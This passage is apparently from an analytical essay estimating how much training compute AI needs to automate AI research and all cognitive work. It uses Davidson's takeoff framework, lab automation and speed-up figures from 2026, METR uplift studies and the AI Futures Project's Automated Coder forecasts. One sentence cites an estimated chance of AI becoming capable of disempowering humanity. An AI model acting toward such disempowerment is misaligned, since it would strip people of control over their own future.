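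A skill that takes a person a working month would be a harder test. With 160-hour episodes, the same formula gives about 8e30 FLOP for a model of Llama's size, which is within the 2026 range, and 4e36 for a brain-sized one, which is far beyond it. If a model of roughly Llama's size succeeded at such a skill, that would be strong evidence for a lower requirement, even if developers had to train it on month-long episodes. ARC-AGI-3 can't provide that evidence because its games are too short.

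The meaning of the gap between 70.3% and 100% depends on what the adapted test setup changed. A test setup is the software that shows the game to the model, records earlier moves and passes on the model's next action. If the adapted version only presented that record in a form the model handles better, the standard score understates how well GPT-6.2 Astra learns. If it also supplied a method for exploring unfamiliar games, people did part of the work that the benchmark was meant to test. Such a method might still be useful and would add almost nothing to training compute, but it might not help with skills that look nothing like a grid game. Running the adapted setup on a very different unfamiliar task would show how much of the improvement carries over.

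## What does the automation seen so far imply for Davidson's full-automation threshold?

Davidson's framework covers all the cognitive work that employers pay for, not only the tasks that benchmark designers picked. His curve links effective compute to the share of that work that AI could automate. The share that current models could automate and the effective compute used to train them give their position on the curve, and so their distance from full automation. A calculation from early 2025 that used this method lowered Davidson's threshold from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP, but it relied on a guess about how much AI research the models of 2024 could automate. AI companies have since published figures on how much of their research AI carries out, which provide a check on the result.

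### The curve and its gap

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI trained with 1e32 eFLOP can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI trained with 1e36 eFLOP can readily perform all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would need no more than a year to adapt, so an AI that could do a job only after a five-year overhaul of the business wouldn't count.

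The top of the curve is based on Cotra's estimate, which had a median of about 1e35 FLOP. Davidson shifted her distribution up by a factor of ten in his simulations because performing every cognitive task is a stricter requirement than being transformative. The distance between the 20% point and the top, which he calls the effective FLOP gap, is his own estimate, and he thinks the evidence for it is weak.

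Some of that evidence comes from earlier models. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from automating a fifth of all tasks to automating all of them, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude in training compute. Trends in language benchmarks suggested that some benchmarks would take about four orders of magnitude more compute to solve than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

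Evidence from human brain sizes suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a brain that is 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this, "heroically" by his own account, to 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger, which seemed enough to go from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them. A model ten times larger might need a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

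He also considered how hard it is to automate part of a job. The tasks in a job depend on each other, and companies have arranged them around one person who knows the full context. If AI has to be nearly good enough to replace that person before it is much use, the gap is small. But if training on short horizons is enough for the first 20% of tasks and the rest need long horizons, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude, roughly the ratio between a month and ten seconds. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered one to eight plausible.

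Davidson thought that 1e27 eFLOP, about 300 times what he took to be the state of the art, wouldn't be enough to automate 20% of tasks. This low-end judgement seems to have been right. Llama 3.1 405B was close to that level in 2020 terms, and it clearly couldn't take over a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

Epoch AI built an interactive version of the model, and its code gives the compute levels for partial automation. With Davidson's best guesses, automation starts at 1e30 eFLOP and reaches 10% at about 1e31 and 50% at about 5e33. The written report and the interactive model both set the full-automation threshold at 1e36 eFLOP, but the report measures effective compute relative to 2020 algorithms and the interactive model relative to 2022 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the interactive model's threshold is about nine times higher than the report's in the same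 units.

### Working backwards from the models of 2024

The 2025 calculation, which Scott Alexander credits to John Crox, ran this reasoning in reverse. Crox estimated that companies could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research with the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He estimated their training compute at between 5e26 and 1e27 eFLOP with 2022 algorithms. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B, at the low end, comes from its disclosed size and data. For o1, he had only OpenAI's usage price, from which he guessed the number of parameters.

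Below 20%, Crox assumed that the automated share doubles with every half order of magnitude of effective compute. Going from 2.5% to 20% therefore takes three doublings, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and Davidson's gap from 20% to full automation adds another four. Increasing 5e26 to 1e27 by 5.5 orders of magnitude gives 1.6e32 to 3e32, and Crox used 2e32.

He conceded that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. His main evidence was RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR gave to AI agents and human experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored about as well as people who worked for four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost, but people gained much more from extra time. An earlier METR evaluation had found that models performed about as well as a good researcher working for 30 minutes. Epoch AI had also interviewed AI researchers, who disagreed about how soon AI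 would do much of their work but expected it to automate software engineering first and the choice of hypotheses later.

None of this yields a percentage, because a model that matches four hours of an expert's work on a self-contained problem could be useful for a large part of a researcher's job or very little of it. As a rough check, Crox suggested that if AI could do 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, the researcher should be willing to pay about $500 a month for it. He thought many would pay more.

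Being somewhat wrong about the share of research tasks that models could automate doesn't change the threshold much. Anything from 1% to 10% seemed reasonable to him, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes the threshold by about one and a half orders of magnitude. The size of the compute gap between 1% and 100% automation makes a bigger difference. His conservative case starts from 1% automation, which gives a threshold of about 1e33 on the original curve. He then widened the gap from six orders of magnitude to eight, which raised the threshold to 1e35. His aggressive case assumes 10% automation and a gap of only 4.5 orders of magnitude, which gives a threshold of about 2e30.

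Crox's figure assumes 2022 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the equivalent figure for 2020 algorithms is about 2e33, roughly 500 times lower than the 1e36 in Davidson's report.

### Checking the prediction in 2026

On Crox's lowered curve, AI should be able to automate 20% of research tasks at about 2e28 eFLOP in 2022 terms, a level of automation he expected by the end of 2026. The frontier run assumed earlier for 2026 uses 5e26 physical FLOP. If efficiency has doubled every year, that run equals 8e27 eFLOP in 2022 terms, and the curve predicts about 12% automation. If efficiency has tripled every year, the run equals 4e28 eFLOP and the curve predicts 25%. If efficiency tripled until 2023 and then grew tenfold a year, the run equals 1.5e30 eFLOP, and AI should already be able to automate slightly more than half of the tasks.

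Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is close to the middle prediction. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for which the company had its own models rate the work. People still supervised that work.

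The match is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic and Davidson count different things. Davidson's share covers the tasks people did in 2020, weighted by value, while Anthropic's covers the work its staff and models do now, which has shifted toward what AI is good at. If engineers run ten times as many routine experiments because Claude can handle them, Claude's share of the work goes up even though it hasn't taken over any more of the old tasks. But Davidson would also count tasks that AI performs within a project led by a person, which a measure of who leads could miss.

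The level of automation at Google DeepMind depends heavily on how it is measured. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI wrote 91.3% of the lab's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of proposed changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts themselves.

Neither number is Davidson's share. The 11.9% leaves out everything AI did on the changes where a person stepped in, and the 91.3% covers only writing code, which is just part of an engineer's job. If, for illustration, writing code accounts for a fifth of the value of AI research, then automating 91% of it automates about 18% of the research.

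Models also seem to be getting better at deciding what to do next, which matters more for research than how much code they write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment based on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But a research project involves many such decisions, and a model that is good at each one separately may still be unable to complete the whole project.

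### What the speed of research suggests

The share can also be estimated from how much faster research has become. In Davidson's model, automating a share x of research tasks multiplies the research done per year by at least:

1 / (1 − x)

Automating 26% of tasks would make research 1.35 times as fast if the only gain came from people concentrating on the tasks that remain. But companies can also run many more copies of an AI than they had workers on the automated tasks. Davidson's best guess is that with unlimited copies the multiplier rises to the cube of this figure, which would make research about 2.5 times as fast.

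Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By Davidson's formula, a less than twofold speed-up means that AI has automated less than half of the tasks, or less than about a fifth if the company could run as many copies of the AI as it liked.

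An outside assessment found faster progress, though on a slightly different measure. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration came from AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. More computing power or more researchers could account for some of the doubling, so AI's contribution was probably smaller than a factor of two. Outsiders can't check the estimate very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

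Surveys of researchers give much higher numbers. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. By Davidson's formula, that would mean AI had already automated between 37% and 75% of their tasks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that staff had become that productive. It also estimates that speeding up researchers about fivefold would double the overall pace of AI progress.

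Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) explains how the answers could be honest and still mislead. He points out that people asked how much AI helps them tend to imagine doing their current work without it, but they have chosen much of that work because AI makes it easy. He thinks it's better to ask how much faster people would have to work without AI to be willing to give it up. For engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic in April, he estimated about 1.6 times as fast, while the more common question might have produced answers between 3 and 20 times.

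Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its work. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI's contribution may have grown quickly between the two statements, or it may have been important but too small to show up in the lab's measurements.

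A share of about 10% to 30% seems reasonable for the leading companies in the second half of 2026. Google DeepMind's autonomy figures are near the bottom of that range, Anthropic's estimate is near the top, and Anthropic's reported speed-up is consistent with most of it.

### How the threshold moves

The threshold implied by these figures depends on the share and on how much effective compute the models represent. The table uses Crox's version of the curve and converts all figures to 2020 terms, so they are directly comparable with Davidson's 1e36.

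| Share AI could readily automate | Frontier at 3e28 (efficiency doubles yearly) | Frontier at 4e29 (triples yearly) | Frontier at 1e31 (triples to 2023, then tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3e34 | 4e35 | 1e37 |
| 12% | 7e32 | 9e33 | 3e35 |
| 26% | 1e32 | 2e33 | 6e34 |

The estimated threshold for full automation depends on how much automation models have achieved and how fast algorithms have improved. If we accept Anthropic's 26% and assume slow algorithmic progress, models have come a quarter of the way to full automation on little effective compute, so the threshold is only about 1e32. If we instead use the 12% of code changes that needed little human help and assume very fast algorithmic progress, the threshold is about 3e35, roughly 2,000 times higher and close to Davidson's starting estimate.

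Faster algorithmic progress raises the implied threshold because it means that the models took more effective compute to reach the same abilities. It also means that developers gain effective compute more quickly, so a higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean that full automation comes later.

Davidson's original curve is hard to reconcile with 2026 unless algorithms have improved very fast. In that curve, automation starts at 1e30 eFLOP. If efficiency has tripled every year, the 2026 frontier is below that point, and the curve predicts that AI can't readily automate any research tasks. If the frontier is instead at 1e31 eFLOP, the curve predicts that AI can automate 10% of them, which would fit Google DeepMind's autonomy figure. So a forecaster can keep the 1e36 threshold for AI research by assuming that AI can automate only a low share of tasks and that algorithms have improved quickly,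 but most other combinations lower the threshold by one to four orders of magnitude.

### Did automation rise too fast for the curve?

Anthropic estimated that in February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development. On Crox's curve, going from 1% to 26% takes about 2.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, which is only about half an order of magnitude in six months.

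The inferred threshold therefore depends heavily on which month is used. If efficiency has tripled every year and the August frontier was at 4e29 eFLOP, the February frontier was at about 1e29. February's share of below 1% then implies a threshold above 1e35, while the August share implies one of 2e33. The requirement can't have fallen by a factor of more than 50 in half a year, so either the curve or the measure must be wrong.

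If the measure is right, Davidson's curve should be much steeper. Compressing the curve so that the rise from 1% to 26% takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute shrinks his gap from four orders of magnitude to slightly less than one, just below the bottom of his range. Full automation of AI research would then take only about seven times the August models' effective compute, or 3e30 FLOP in 2020 terms.

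I doubt the figures support such a conclusion. Whether Claude "leads" a piece of work is a yes-or-no judgement, but its contribution varies by degree. If that contribution grew steadily from 40% to 60% on typical projects, for example, and the cutoff for leading were 50%, the share of work counted as led by Claude could jump from almost none to most. Staff may also have handed over tasks in the summer that earlier models could already have led. By the same measure, the share in late 2024 would have been close to zero, so Crox's 2.5% must refer to a looser kind of automation. His starting point and Anthropic's August figure therefore don't belong on the same curve.

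Better data could settle some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to capital instead of labor. These measures would be harder to distort than a model's rating of its own contribution, though they wouldn't measure how much of the 2020 mix of tasks AI could do. For now, nearly all the information is what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out.

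### Has AI reached 20% of the whole economy?

Davidson's curve was meant for all cognitive work, and AI research is a tiny part of that. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, about half of which pays for human labor. AI that took over 20% of that labor would be worth about $10 trillion a year, or about $500 billion for each percentage point.

AI companies earn far less than $10 trillion. In July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures quoted in Willison (2026). Their combined rate was about 1% of $10 trillion.

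Revenue understates what AI adds to the economy, because customers wouldn't buy it unless they gained more than they paid. Greenblatt guesses that the effect on GDP is about three times revenue. He put the revenue of all general-purpose AI at roughly $100 billion in April, of which Anthropic and OpenAI made $55 billion. If other companies' revenue had stayed the same until July, the total would have been about $150 billion and the effect on GDP about $450 billion. AI would then be doing slightly less than 1% of the world's cognitive work by value.

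Heavy business use of AI also looks rare. Anthropic told investors that about 6,000 customers spend at least $100,000 a year with it, roughly the cost of employing one professional in a rich country. A company that used AI for a fifth of its cognitive work would normally spend far more than that, unless the AI was very cheap.

Productivity statistics can't show whether AI does 1% or 2% of the work. Greenblatt estimates that AI made up about 0.5% of American GDP in April, excluding investment in data centers. He adds that much of the benefit may come as better products, which GDP measures badly. But if AI were doing 20% of the world's cognitive work, output would be at least 10% higher, and the increase would be obvious even without careful statistics.

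### Ability and deployment

All of these figures measure what AI does, while Davidson's curve is about what it could readily do. His definition allows organisations a year to adapt if they make it a priority, which most haven't done. Newer models may also be much more capable than the ones businesses have built into their work. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so customers were still finding new uses.

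Davidson expected a long delay between AI being able to do tasks and being widely used for them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his summary of the report, he guessed that AI might go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, but that putting it to work on more than 95% of them would take about ten. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth, workers resist being replaced, and managers are cautious about letting machines make decisions. He gave a 15% chance to AI becoming capable of disempowering humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy, which he equates with about 6% of cognitive tasks.

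So low revenue doesn't rule out a high share, but it is still some evidence against one. For AI to "readily" perform a task in Davidson's sense, businesses would have to profit from using it, so tasks that AI could perform only at a loss don't count toward the share. The *Financial Times* article that Willison quotes reports that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Some customers may not have learned what the best model can do, in which case it is more capable than its sales suggest. Others may have found that the improvement isn't worth the price.

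Taking the 1% at face value would barely change Davidson's threshold. If efficiency triples every year, the table gives 4e35, less than half an order of magnitude below 1e36. This figure is best read as a high estimate, because the share AI could readily automate must be at least as large as the share it automates profitably now.

### Is AI research easier to automate than other work?

The figures from AI companies give a lower threshold than the economy-wide ones, and part of the difference may be real. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review of Davidson's report, lists several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. It involves a lot of programming, and a computer can often check whether code works. Benchmarks make progress easy to measure. The research requires almost no physical work, and AI companies are better placed than anyone to reorganise their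 work around AI. But research also takes deep understanding and creativity, and models still do badly on open-ended projects.

Davidson guessed that AI would be able to automate between 20% and 40% of AI research by the time it could automate 20% of the economy. Crox measured the share for AI research but used it to estimate the threshold for all cognitive work, which is valid only if the two are equally easy to automate. If the 40% figure is right, the threshold should be about 1.1 orders of magnitude higher, which is the distance between 20% and 40% on the curve. With efficiency tripling every year, Anthropic's 26% then implies an economy-wide threshold of about 2e34 instead of 2e33. The same correction implies that AI could readily do about 7% of the economy's cognitive work, several times what it seems to be doing.

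This is a plausible way to reconcile the two sets of figures, and it lowers Davidson's threshold by one to two orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks, as Cotra did in 2022, that automating AI research would be transformative in itself can use the research figure of 2e33 without correction.

### The part of the curve nobody has observed

Knowing exactly what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform today would leave most of the uncertainty about full automation in place. Suppose AI could readily perform exactly 20% of cognitive tasks at 4e29 eFLOP. Full automation would then require 4e30 eFLOP if the gap between the two thresholds is one order of magnitude, 4e33 if it is four (Davidson's best guess), and 4e37 if it is eight. Davidson's whole range of gaps was plausible before the 2026 models appeared, and knowing that they can do the easiest fifth of tasks reveals little about the hardest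 ones.

The interactive model makes this worse because one number, the gap, sets the spacing of all the points on the curve, including those below 20%. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought but doesn't change the 20% point. The model then lowers the compute needed for 5% automation by a factor of about 12, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. Davidson didn't expect the true curve to have exactly this shape. Crox also doubted the shape but kept it, mainly so that his results would be comparable.

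The reviewer thought Davidson's gap was probably too small. Comparisons between people with larger and smaller brains can only set a minimum for the gap, because human minds are all built alike, whereas AI can be far better than people at one task and hopeless at another. The reviewer thought Davidson should have taken the largest minimum instead of averaging this kind of evidence with evidence from benchmarks. Some difficulties may also add up. If the compute needed for language tasks varies by four orders of magnitude, and the need for reinforcement learning adds another four, the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks could exceed eight.

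Yet the same reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if a new technique, comparable to step-by-step reasoning, had led to full automation within a few years. The two views are compatible because AI using a new method could do the hardest tasks without the enormous extra compute that 2020 methods would need.

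## What requirement do trends in time horizon, coding uplift and revenue imply?

Davidson's curve is least certain at the top, where AI can do everything. The AI Futures Project focuses on a milestone much closer to the present, the Automated Coder, which is an AI that a leading AI company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

AI Futures Project starts with a quantity that has risen with effective compute and decides what value it would have once an Automated Coder exists. It then extends the trend to that value and takes the effective compute at that point as the requirement. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) used METR's time horizon, and in August 2026 the group added coding uplift and company revenue.

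### Extending the time horizon

The time-horizon method depends on two judgments that can't be settled from the data. One is how long an Automated Coder's horizon would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wondered whether a month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. A 100-year horizon is 1,200 times as long as a one-month horizon, so reaching it would take about ten more doublings. If horizons double every four months and effective compute grows tenfold a year, those doublings add 3.4 orders of magnitude to the requirement.

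The other judgment is whether each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of extra effective compute. The group expects each doubling to take less than the last, because it thinks AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. The horizon would then be infinite, a point that steady doubling never reaches. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching to steady doubling delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

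Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, examined this assumption in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He found that changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely.

Time horizons started growing faster in 2024, as we would expect if each doubling is easier than the last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo was inclined to reject that explanation because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to reach infinity. He attributed the speedup to reinforcement learning, but the slowdown we would expect if he were right hadn't arrived by November 2026. This makes the accelerating trend somewhat more plausible.

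### Working through the uplift model

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. The AI Futures Project now prefers it to time horizon because it's easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how long its horizon would be. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all. If U is the uplift:

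Months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2[(U needed − 1) / (U now − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that coding uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes about 21 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 60-fold (1.8 orders of magnitude) in that time.

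The frontier in mid-2026 was plausibly between 3e28 and 1e31 eFLOP in 2020 terms, so the Automated Coder would need between 2e30 and 6e32 eFLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, it would need 2e31. The top of the range is probably too low, because it assumes that efficiency alone grows tenfold a year. If physical compute also grew fivefold a year, effective compute would rise by three orders of magnitude in 21 months, and the requirement would be 1e34.

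The group's full model treats coding as a collection of tasks of varying difficulty. The share that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, and today's uplift and its growth rate determine the shape of that curve. In the model, uplift is typically 32x at the point where AI could do all the tasks alone. Kokotajlo uses 20x because companies may hand some tasks to AI even where it does them less efficiently than people.

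With Kokotajlo's inputs, this method gives a median date of October 2027 and an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031, as quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that range corresponds to about 0.25 to nearly 5 extra orders of magnitude of effective compute.

### How much of the drop from 1e36 comes from the lower bar?

Davidson's 1e36 FLOP is for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, but an Automated Coder only has to write software. Kwa (2026) asked people what share of AI researchers' time went to coding before AI, and the typical answer was about half. On that basis, an Automated Coder would automate roughly half of AI research. Davidson's original curve reaches 50% automation at about 5e33 FLOP, 2.3 orders of magnitude below 1e36. If AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, the earlier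 correction for that lowers the requirement by another 1.1 orders of magnitude.

The gap between 1e36 and 2e31 is 4.7 orders of magnitude. The lower bar accounts for 2.3 to 3.4 of them, so only 1.3 to 2.4 are a real reduction in the estimate. This is similar to the reduction implied by Anthropic's automation figures.

### How much does AI speed up engineers?

The best-controlled evidence gives the lowest estimates of coding uplift. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, begun that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI and the newcomers 4% faster, uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

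METR thinks the second experiment underestimates the speed-up. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back some of their tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for the value of what they produced, depending on the question's wording. The difference fits Greenblatt's point that people now do some work only because AI makes it easy. METR's staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first experiment, gave lower answers than any other group.

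Records of actual work have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that AI made seven METR staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it, and treated this as a soft upper bound on their true uplift. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the work of 41 engineers on OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days when an engineer contributed code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

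Anthropic's staff survey gave an average of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt's estimate for April, published by Redwood Research, was 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x for all research staff. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between these figures.

Anthropic also disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa worked out what this implies for research as a whole. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then:

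Researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^β

With β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8x. The result barely changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the formula assumes. A bigger concern is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first experiment, developers' code was about 1.8 times as long when they used AI, although the estimate was very uncertain. Researchers may also produce code of little value. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x.

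In the basic version of this calculation, though, coding itself has become eight times as fast. If that is the right measure of coding uplift, much less progress is needed to reach an Automated Coder. Correcting for longer code would reduce the speedup to about 4.4x, still more than twice Kokotajlo's figure.

The growth rate of uplift is even less certain. Kokotajlo's main evidence is that Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x for Mythos Preview the following spring. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in about seven months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual capability trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. He chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who think growth is slower.

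He points out that exaggeration by the staff doesn't matter unless it has been getting worse. This is true if they always inflate AI's contribution by the same proportion. But if they always added 0.2 to the real uplift, for example, then real uplift minus one rose from 0.05 to 2.8, which is nearly six doublings. When uplift is close to 1x, small errors have a large effect on the growth rate. The September figure also came from heavy users of Claude Code, whereas the later one came from a poll of 130 staff. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in between, power users gave a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. *wunan's Shortform* quotes Hjalmar Wijk's suspicion that these answers were inflated.

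METR's survey suggests slower growth. Its respondents put the value they gained from AI at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, which means the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months and put an Automated Coder seven years away. But most of them don't work at leading AI companies, and people may be poor at predicting exponential growth.

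The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input | Doublings needed | Months | OOMs above the mid-2026 frontier, at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | 1.8 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | 3.7 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Uplift now 8x | 1.4 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | 2.5 |
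| 32x needed | 5.0 | 25 | 2.1 |

The disagreement about current uplift matters most, but even 1.04x adds only about two orders of magnitude to the requirement.

### Extending revenue

The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points, and that the index is rising by 15 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase adds 15 points, so revenue also rises tenfold.

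Suppose, for illustration, that the first company with an Automated Coder would earn $1 trillion a year. Reaching that from Anthropic's $65 billion would take 1.2 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and reaching $10 trillion would take 2.2. The group expects revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, the requirements rise to 1.5 and 2.8 orders of magnitude.

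Revenue is a poor measure of how well AI can code. Readers of the update objected that revenue could keep rising through wider adoption and generous financing without any improvement in the models, or that competition could hold prices down as the models improved. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute companies use to serve customers.

### METR's simpler model

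Kwa built his own model in February 2026 because the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was hard to understand. METR's version has eight. It forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, f, from effective compute, E:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / E)^v)

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, and v sets how quickly the share rises. Uplift is 1 / (1 − f), as in Davidson's basic formula. Combining the two formulas gives:

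Uplift − 1 = (E / E_half)^v

So uplift minus one grows exponentially when effective compute does, as in Kokotajlo's simple model. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. His range for v then implies that uplift minus one doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's doubling time is five months, at the fast end of that range.

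This makes a big difference to the requirement. Kwa assumes that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of the work at the start of 2026. Using the middle of his ranges, it would take 4.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute to reach 95% automation, which corresponds to Kokotajlo's 20x uplift. If efficiency has tripled every year, the frontier at the start of 2026 was about 1e29 eFLOP in 2020 terms, so the requirement is 2e33 eFLOP, a hundred times Kokotajlo's. The comparison is rough because Kwa's uplift covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding.

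Kwa's main forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. By the same calculation, this would take about 2e35 eFLOP, close to Davidson's estimate of 1e36 for automating all cognitive work. Across Kwa's range for v, the requirement varies from 2e32 to 2e38 eFLOP. AI could therefore reach this level fairly early even if the requirement is high, as long as effective compute keeps growing quickly.

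His two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. When he varied the parameters, v and the rate at which software improvements get harder to find affected the date most. Only v changes the requirement, since the other parameter determines how soon developers reach it. He doubts anyone can test the model on data from before 2026, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

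His model is deliberately conservative. AI never automates the last bit of the work, so taken literally, the model implies that no amount of compute would produce an Automated Coder. In the AI Futures Model, the S-shaped curve levels off at 105% by default instead of 100%, which guarantees that AI can eventually do all the work. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. We can't tell from current uplift which assumption is right, because the two curves differ mainly near full automation.

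### Do the three methods confirm each other?

The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement made him slightly more confident, because he had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results. The AI Futures Project says its members may still have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

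The methods use different data but share the same assumptions about how effective compute grows. Each also requires a guess about the Automated Coder's time horizon, its coding uplift or its maker's revenue, none of which anyone has observed. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in about two years will tend to find a threshold plausible if current trends reach it in about two years. So the agreement between the methods mainly shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with each other.

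Checking the forecasts would provide better evidence. If uplift was 2x in August 2026 and uplift minus one doubles every five months, uplift should reach 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June 2027. METR could detect a change that large by asking the same people the same questions again, even if their answers were all somewhat too high.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's update raised the more basic objection that, however much AI speeds up programmers, a company that fires them all gets nothing from the AI unless it can work alone. One of the model's creators replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift is a reasonable measure of how close AI is to doing all of it.

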